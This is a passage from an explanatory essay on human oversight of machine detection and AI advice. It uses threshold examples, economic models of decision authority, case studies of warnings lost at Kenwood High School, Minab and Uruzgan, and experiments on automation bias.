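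| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Total flags | Time for each flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 30 minutes |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 100 | 109 | 4.4 minutes |
| Loose | 10 | 0 | 999 | 1,009 | 29 seconds |

At the strict setting, the reviewer can study every flag carefully, but four of the ten real cases never reach her. At the loose setting, all ten reach her, but with so many false alarms that she has less than half a minute per flag. She formally decides the most cases at the loose setting, where she is least able to decide them well. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these situations, often without looking at any cases.

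The reviewer can't see this problem in her records. Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure a subordinate's real authority is to count how often his boss overrules him. By that measure, a careful reviewer at the middle setting appears to be firmly in charge, since she overrules the detector on 100 of its 109 flags. But the count leaves out the case the detector missed. Aghion and Tirole say the count needs a similar correction for proposals that a subordinate withholds because he expects a refusal. To find a detector's misses, someone has to look at cases it didn't flag, which is slow when misses are rare. A random check of 500 of the 9,891 unflagged cases would have about a 5 percent chance of including the missed one.

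### Giving a person the last word to keep her working

An organisation might keep a person in charge to motivate her effort, even if a machine would often choose better. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) develop this argument in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI does the boss's investigating. With probability *E*, the AI learns what every project is worth, at no extra cost, and picks the best one for the organisation. A human employee can also learn this, but it takes effort, and she has her own preferences among the projects. The organisation decides in advance whether the employee or the AI has the final say, and the other can only advise.

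If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. If she has the final say, her work also lets her choose her own favourite over the AI's, so she has more reason to do it.

An invented example can illustrate the paper's formulas, assuming that the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The AI learns the answer half the time. The employee's favourite project is worth 90 percent as much to the organisation as the best project, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to her as her favourite.

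| Arrangement | How often the employee learns the answer | Value to the organisation (best possible = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee decides, with no AI | 100% | 90 |
| Employee decides, AI advises | 75% | 80 |
| AI decides, employee advises | 50% | 72.5 |

If the organisation has this AI, it does better to leave the decision with the employee. It would do better still without the AI, because she makes less effort when she can fall back on it, and it fails to learn the answer half the time. Here the AI would have to learn the answer in about 89 percent of cases to be worth having, and at that point the organisation should also let it make the final decision.

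An organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable machine to the best one available, and might even prefer a biased one. If the AI tends to recommend projects that the employee dislikes, she works harder to avoid depending on it. Athey and colleagues call this design "antagonistic AI". These results hold only if her effort responds strongly to the machine's quality and her preferences are not far from the organisation's. Otherwise, a better machine is always preferable.

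The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Those with the worse algorithm spent longer on the applications and judged them more accurately than those with the better one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who checked facts online also made less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss was too small to justify hiding the AI's assessment from them. The best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its assessment. A version of the paper from August 2026 estimates that, with a much newer model doing the fact-checking, even this policy would barely improve on full automation. An employer would need to measure how its own staff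 respond before deliberately choosing a less accurate algorithm.

Less effort isn't always a loss. Acemoglu et al. (2026) point out that people may put in less work mainly because they can now make good decisions without it. The table above doesn't count the effort the AI saves the employee.

The argument for a weaker machine also applies poorly to filters. The employee in the model can find good projects on her own, but a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't look for the ones the machine missed, however motivated she is. A deliberately weakened detector might make her more careful with false alarms, but it would also miss more real cases, which she would have no way to catch.

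### Prediction and judgment

A more appealing reason to keep a person at the end of the process is that she does a different kind of work from the machine. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction, and use "judgment" to mean working out what the possible outcomes are worth. A machine may predict from a scan how likely a mass is to be dangerous, but someone still has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary operation against the harm of a late one.

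A related talk, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows how better prediction can make one kind of judgment more valuable and another less valuable. In its radiology example, the safe choice is an invasive procedure to identify a mass, and the risky choice is to wait and see whether more symptoms develop. When scans are poor, doctors choose the procedure by default, and judgment helps by finding patients who could safely wait. As scans improve, waiting becomes the usual choice, and judgment is most useful for spotting patients for whom waiting has a hidden downside, who might include someone about to spend six months far from a hospital.

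A detector that flags cases has some judgment built into it, even though the argument so far seems to support letting a machine perceive and a person evaluate and act. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds one more real case and adds about 900 false alarms. Whoever makes that change has made a value judgment, before the reviewer sees anything, that finding the extra case is worth the false alarms. If the detector passed on its scores for all 10,000 cases, the reviewer could choose her own threshold, but she would need the time and knowledge to choose it well.

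*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats producing information and deciding how much authority to give it as separate organisational tasks. This separation is easiest when the machine's output is a number. Park observes that a language model typically recommends an action and gives reasons for it, so a busy manager who accepts the recommendation has delegated the judgment along with the prediction.

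### What the signature is worth

A person who must sign can stop any action that the machine proposes, but how well she can use that power depends on what she knows. If the reviewer of the 109 flags sees only that the detector flagged them, she can't tell the 9 real cases from the 100 false ones. She can only sign all of them, none of them, or some at random, so the detector has done all the useful sorting. The European Union's highest court dealt with a similar pattern in SCHUFA, a case about lenders that rely heavily on a credit score.

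The best reply is that she may have her own information. Suppose she can apply a second test that is right 90 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of the detector's. She would approve about 18 of the 109 flags, of which 8 would be real. She would reject 90 of the 100 false alarms, along with about one real case. She would then have most of the control over what happens to flagged cases, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, since an informed boss has real as well as formal authority. Stanislav Petrov had independent information of this kind when he judged the 1983 Soviet missile warning to be false.

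Even a reviewer who knows little can use her signature to get information. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss who fears a harmful project can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate shows her evidence that it isn't harmful. The bank's employee could refuse to freeze an account until she sees the payments that triggered the flag. But she has to be able to check what she receives, because a written explanation she can't verify is just another recommendation.

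A person's information often overlaps with the machine's even when the two seem independent, as when a radiologist and a program read the same blurred scan. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes research on radiologists who ignored this overlap and gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that developers could train AI to focus on information people aren't already using.

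The person who signs also has to keep gathering her own information after the machine has become good, when doing so seems least worthwhile. And she may struggle to find out how good the machine is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) study a person who supervises a machine's high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. According to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from their business school, ESMT Berlin, they found that the setting itself can prevent the supervisor from learning whether the machine decides better than she does. For instance, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not find out for years whether the patient needed one.

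The second test in the example still doesn't help with the tenth case, because the reviewer applies it only to cases the detector flags. To find the tenth case, she needs information from outside the detector, such as a phone call from a customer whose money is missing.

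## How do warnings get lost between the perceiver and the actor?

A bank customer may notice missing money that the bank's software hasn't detected, but her call helps only if it reaches someone who can freeze the account. Correct information can be inside the right organisation and still not reach the person about to act on the opposite belief. This happened at a school in Maryland in 2025, before a missile strike in Iran in 2026 and before a helicopter attack in Afghanistan in 2010, though the handoff failed in a different way each time.

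### Kenwood: the cancellation the principal didn't see

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County and handcuffed him. He had been holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a program that searches the school system's security camera images for guns, had flagged him. Staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived.

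Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out how the process should work. Omnilert sends an alert, and trained staff in the central safety office look at the image and validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, they notify the police; otherwise, no one takes further action. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes," so a principal has no part in the decision. The software is therefore the perceiver, the safety office is the evaluator and authoriser, and the police are the actors.

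| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The head of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

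Three people evaluated a false alarm and correctly dismissed it within about two minutes. Eleven minutes later the principal, who didn't know they had dismissed it, passed on the original alert.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation also came by text message. The inspector general found that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message." The principal was examining the evidence closely, as a conscientious reviewer should, and this probably made the cancellation easier to miss.

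The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but the published timeline doesn't show whether this was before or after the call to the resource officer. According to the principal, the cancellation became known only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

The report also changed as people passed it on. It began as an image that a program had flagged and trained staff had rejected. By the time officers set out, according to the school system, it was "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon." Omnilert had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. The description the officers received didn't mention the program or how rarely its alerts need a police response, facts that would have given them a reason to doubt that there was a gun.

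Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The police department therefore had the alert directly, and one of its facilitators had helped cancel it. But the precinct acted on a phone call from the resource officer, and news of the cancellation didn't reach it by that route. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported a related finding that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved, which could create dangerous situations.

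Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone ignores a real gun, but more likely that someone misses a cancellation. If each of fifteen people independently has a 2 percent chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. This does no harm if that person can't start a response. At Kenwood, the principal was officially notified only for information, but could still start a response by phone.

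Training might have helped. Staff told the inspector general's investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but there were no attendance logs to confirm it. Only a few meetings on the alerts had taken place, and nobody had received individual training. School officials said administrators are expected to deal directly with the central safety office during an incident. A principal who has never practised this may reasonably turn to the nearest police officer when a gun seems to be on the grounds. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

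A company spokesperson blamed the software's error on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general found no racial bias, but the student's grandfather disputes that finding. Neither dispute affects the handoff, because the reviewers had already caught the error.

### Minab: the note that nobody received

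On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in the country's south-east. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and its building had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on the investigation, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

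Reported death tolls differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

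Anyone comparing satellite images could have seen that the school and the base formed one compound in 2013, and that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that coloured walls were visible from above as early as 2018 and that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

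At least one American analyst apparently noticed that the site had changed. According to the fullest account, Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg, the analyst was examining possible future targets in Iran and entered a remark in a digital intelligence tool. One person familiar with the matter dated the remark to 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

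The remark is known only through anonymous sources, and its exact wording is not public. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. In July, a CNN source also described a finding that stayed in a separate tool. These accounts are consistent, but the outlets may have shared some sources. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting without adding evidence.

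A ship's lookout reports to a particular officer, who hears the report and has to respond, but the analyst's remark had no such recipient. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. At least two of the systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically had no connection to it. A replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies." An analyst can therefore record an observation thoroughly without anyone changing the target record, which is a separate job.

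Keeping such a database current is a huge task. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was ten or twenty years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the critical information on several thousand targets there took more than a year. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises CNN's report that analysts preparing for the Iran campaign updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. This is sensible for finding missile launchers, which move, but a list of coordinates won't show whether a building's occupants have changed.

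In CNN's account, one warning did reach senior commanders. Three people familiar with the decisions said the targeting platform flagged some records as old and in need of checking, and that the commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three said they did so for "expediency." US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If this is true, the commanders knew that many of their records might be wrong, while an analyst had recorded the specific error in one of them. The general warning was easier to set aside because it applied to so many targets and didn't identify the school.

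The military also had a procedure that might have brought the two together, called "target vetting", in which officials review disagreements about what a target is, along with any new imagery. It is optional under US doctrine, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether it used this process. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, regardless of its own doctrine.

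### Was the software to blame?

The US military used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, in the campaign. The program combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and other intelligence in one display, and can suggest targets and ways to attack them. It also draws on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Two accounts differ on how much this contributed to the strike.

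The first explanation is human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list people had compiled over decades. They believed analysts missed the changes in the imagery, overlooked public information about the school, or failed to add that information to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because even an internet search would have turned up the school.

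The second account, which appeared later, blames how people used the software. According to another Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives more detail, at second hand. Officials familiar with the investigation said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, and it did not. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies."

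Both accounts can be true. People let the record go stale, and others may then have assumed the software would notice. Such an assumption removes an evaluator without anyone deciding to, because the officers believe the system has checked the data and the company believes checking it is the military's job. This is close to automation bias, although the staff trusted a check that Maven apparently wasn't making.

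The evidence is inconclusive about how the school got onto that day's list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's role in this strike unclear. He also reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's account that people compiled the list. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

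Speed mattered on either account. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers had prepared many of these targets in advance and many people worked on them at once, so 86 seconds isn't how long anyone had to review each target. But officials said the pace left less time for checks before approval.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026. One of Bloomberg's sources said investigators submitted their report in April, and the Los Angeles Times reported in June that Central Command was reviewing it. The Straits Times reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was to blame. Congress was considering requiring the Pentagon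 to hand over the final report within thirty days of completing it.

Information must also go back from the actor to the perceiver, so that the people who keep the records learn what a strike actually hit. CNN's reporting, carried by Egypt Independent, suggests that this feedback was incomplete too. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and most thorough phase of its damage assessment, a job the agency almost always does. The agency that had supplied the outdated data had taken part only in the more superficial first review.

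### Uruzgan: children who became adolescents

On 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was operating with Afghan soldiers near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. Three vehicles were travelling in the area before dawn, carrying more than two dozen people, who turned out to be civilians. The attack on the vehicles involved no lost message or disconnected database.

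Each group of Americans who dealt with the vehicles had a different part of the picture.

1. Video screeners at a base in Florida watched footage from a Predator drone and typed what they saw into a chat room.
2. The drone's crew, in Nevada, watched the same video. One member read the screeners' messages to the pilot and the camera operator.
3. The pilot spoke by radio to a controller on the ground in Afghanistan, who advised the ground commander. The commander had the authority to order an attack, and relied on these spoken descriptions of what the drone could see.
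4. Two helicopter crews arrived near the end to carry out the attack.

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation, and the US government later released much of the record, including a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. Readers can trace one doubt through that record from the screeners almost to the commander.

The screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. The camera operator didn't believe it and said he didn't think children would be out at that hour. Someone in the cockpit also complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but slow to call out a rifle. The crew had no better view than the screeners, since everyone was watching the same video. The crew discounted the report because it didn't fit what they already believed about the vehicles.

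The crew did pass the doubt on. The pilot told the controller that the screeners were counting 21 "military-aged males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether this meant teenagers or toddlers, and the camera operator said they looked more like adolescents or teens. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. "At least one child" had become "two possible children", then adolescents, and finally an example of an armed opponent. Each person gave a plausible reading of what he had just heard, so nobody had to lie, but each reading made an attack a little easier to justify.

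More than three hours after the crew began following them, the vehicles were heading away from the American soldiers. The commander still believed they were manoeuvring to attack, and he approved the strike. The helicopter crews hit the vehicles with missiles and stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing and suspected that women were present. Estimates of the number killed range from about 15 to 23. About a dozen people were wounded, including a woman and children. The screeners had reported no women, so the commander would have had an incomplete picture even if every report had reached him accurately.

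McHale concluded that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed the drone crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, and for ignoring or playing down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts above the commander for failing to give the commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat.

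A doubt can get lost when a report passes through many people, even if each of them is fairly reliable. If each person passes the doubt on intact nine times out of ten, it survives four handoffs about 66 percent of the time. The odds were probably worse at Uruzgan because the losses weren't random. People who expect an attack tend to interpret ambiguous reports as signs of danger, so passing a report through more of them doesn't average out the error.

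The commander couldn't easily tell how much the report had changed, because he was hearing a weakened summary of other people's observations. If he had been able to ask the screeners how sure they were about the child, he would have heard from people who were looking for children and had not already decided that the convoy was hostile.

### Who knew, and who could act

| | Kenwood | Minab | Uruzgan |
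|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge was | With the safety office, and in a text message the principal hadn't noticed | In an analyst's remark, reportedly from 2019 | With the screeners in Florida |
| Who had power to act | The principal, by calling the police, and then the officers | The commanders who approved targets | The ground commander and the helicopter crews |
| What was missing | A cancellation that reached everyone who could still call the police, and everyone they had told | A route from the analyst's tool to the targeting database | A way for the commander to hear the doubt at its original strength |

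The safety office at Kenwood had the formal authority to end the incident, but cancelling the alert only stopped its own staff from calling the police. The principal had no formal role but was still able to send armed officers to the school. In Minab and Uruzgan, the commanders had the formal authority and could have stopped either attack with an order, but they didn't know the reason to stop it, which someone else already knew.

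The three failures need different fixes, some of which conflict. Copying every analyst's remark to every commander might have saved the school in Minab, but it would also overwhelm commanders, and Kenwood shows that people can miss an important message even on their own phones. Having intermediaries sort the messages reduces the load, but in Uruzgan the intermediaries weakened the doubt. An organisation therefore needs to know which kind of failure it is prone to before it adds or removes recipients.

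A correction is harder to deliver than the report it corrects. The report goes to a known list of people. By the time somebody finds the mistake, some of those people have told others, who may have acted on it or passed it on in different words. After 7:17 p.m., a correction at Kenwood would have had to reach the principal, the resource officer, the precinct and the officers on their way. The longer an evaluator takes, the more people the first report reaches. The evaluators at Kenwood needed only two minutes, but eleven minutes was enough time for the principal to act.

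### Handoffs that leave no investigation

The Kenwood incident shows that a cancellation can get lost, but not how often this happens. Baltimore County's staff handled thousands of Omnilert alerts, and nearly all ended without a call to the police. If the Kenwood alert was the only cancelled one that led officers to draw their guns, the process very rarely fails in this way. But other principals may have missed cancellations and not called anyone. Nobody investigates when a principal reads the cancellation and goes home, and those missed cancellations would leave no record either.

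Hindsight also makes the analyst's remark look more distinctive than it was, because we now know that a missile hit the building. In 2019 it was presumably one of a great many remarks, some of them trivial or mistaken, about a great many sites. We can't judge whether a competent reviewer should have picked it out without knowing how many similar remarks the tool contained and how many proved correct, and no published account gives those figures.

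A working handoff might not have changed the outcome. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, which is plausible. The same argument is less convincing for Uruzgan, where a version of the doubt reached the ground and the attack still went ahead. Commanders who set aside alerts about old records might also have set aside a vague remark about changes to a compound.

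The three records differ widely in quality. Uruzgan has a formal investigation and a transcript, so its chain of messages is the best documented. Kenwood has an inspector general's report and the school system's own published timeline. The Minab account still depends largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming an analyst, a database, a commander or a software company.

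Counts from routine records could fill part of the gap because they would include the handoffs that worked. A school system could check how many recipients open each cancellation notice, and how soon. An intelligence agency could take a random sample of old remarks and count how many reached the targeting database.

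## How well do people check what a machine has perceived?

The staff who reviewed the false gun alert at Kenwood High School correctly rejected it. Other reviewers, including some with years of training, accept a machine's mistakes even when contradicting evidence is on the same screen.

A checker can act on a false alarm or other wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of *commission*, or overlook something because the machine missed it, which they call an error of *omission*. To avoid both, she has to look carefully at what the machine has pointed out and also search where it has pointed out nothing. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases can't do that search. Most of the experiments below showed people the raw evidence, so they tested checking under fairly good conditions.

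### Students in a flight simulator

The best-known early experiment comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges in case a needle went into the red.

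Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 percent), while students with it missed 2.44 (about 41 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students working alone. The aid helped with the many events it got right and did harm on the few it got wrong, so whether it is worth using depends on how serious those few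 are. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81 percent of the time when it was right 94 percent of the time. They knew it made mistakes but still didn't check it often enough to catch them. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

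In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways of getting people to check. Telling them that they *must* verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it didn't reduce omissions. Trained people can remember to check when an instruction appears on the screen, but they get no such reminder when the machine misses an event.

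Students with a few minutes' practice are a poor substitute for pilots, but professional pilots make the same errors. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites simulator studies in which pilots had an error rate of around 55 percent even though they had the information they needed to catch the problem. Errors in a simulator don't endanger anyone, so pilots may not behave the same way in real flights.

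### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether expertise protects people from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

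| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The drop between the two columns probably overstates the harm done by bad advice, because the middle column shows how radiologists did with a correct answer in front of them. An unaided radiologist would probably score somewhere between the two columns, so part of the drop comes from losing good advice.

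A more recent study includes an unaided comparison and looks separately at cancers the machine missed. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published this pilot study in *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie describes it in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten mammogram readers examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eyes. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same ten readers, and says they work for the NHS breast screening programme and have a median of 14 years' experience.

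The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. For these cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of the cancers they found) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. The readers had the whole image each time, but they seem to have treated the absence of a mark as advice that nothing was there.

In another 14 cases the tool had marked something harmless, and readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these with AI, compared with 21 percent without it. The tool's low suspicion scores may have reassured them. In one example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman for more tests when they read her mammogram without AI. The tool marked three areas, which counted as a false alarm, but it gave them suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, and the number of readers wanting a recall fell to two.

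The study had only ten readers, and all of them did the AI round second. If they had simply become less willing to recall anyone by then, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, as happened here. The drop on missed cancers is large enough to take seriously, but a bigger study should vary the order. In a separate Milan study reported by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

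### Why people accept the machine's answer

One explanation is that people search less once a machine has searched for them. The eye-tracking results support this only weakly. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone, and each fixation was about 4 percent shorter. These changes are small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it.

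That would fit a second explanation, *anchoring*, in which a person starts from the machine's answer and doesn't move far enough away from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of anchoring and automation bias in pathology, discusses how to distinguish over-reliance from ordinary mistakes by counting only the cases in which a person first judged correctly, then changed to a wrong answer after seeing the machine's.

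Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A form that lets people accept the machine's answer in one click but requires a written reason for any change will therefore make them agree with it more often, whatever they think of it.

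Workload is a plausible cause of automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. Researchers have mostly found the bias when people were doing several things at once, like the students with the joystick. But it also appears when people have only one task, especially if the machine's answer is hard to verify, and studies of time pressure have had conflicting results.

People may also defer for reasons that have little to do with attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that an operator may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right, whereas she can share the blame with the system if she agrees with it and it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe interacting technical, psychological, social and normative causes of automation bias, so warning people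 about it is unlikely to be enough.

Changing one's mind after seeing a machine's answer is often sensible. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than themselves. When they became more confident without changing the rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. The final ratings alone don't show whether a trainee looked again or deferred to the AI.

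### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested, but they decided at random whether the advice was right, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate.

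People changed their answer 23 percent of the time, and those who had done well during practice changed less often. The predicted rate of switching towards an AI's advice rose from 20 percent among people with the least background in AI to 25 percent in the middle, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to see its limits. The pattern is modest, and few people were at the expert end.

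The earlier survey tested ordinary members of the public, so *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the paper's statistical model predicts that a member of the public would follow wrong AI advice 18 percent of the time and a cadet about 8 percent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a poorly tested one, while the young civilians made almost no distinction.

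Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, where guessing would give 50. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences are harder to adjust for. The public took the survey in 2022, before or around ChatGPT's release, and the cadets took it in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

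The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and treats this as a sign of "algorithm aversion", or unwarranted distrust. This figure does not mean that nearly half of the good advice was wasted.

Judging by the number of trials, the count appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues caution that someone who doesn't switch may just be confident in her first answer. As a real case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, they cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

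### When people improve on the machine

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small but not negligible, at about 0.23 standard deviations.

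People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. To improve on the AI, a person has to know when to overrule it, and someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

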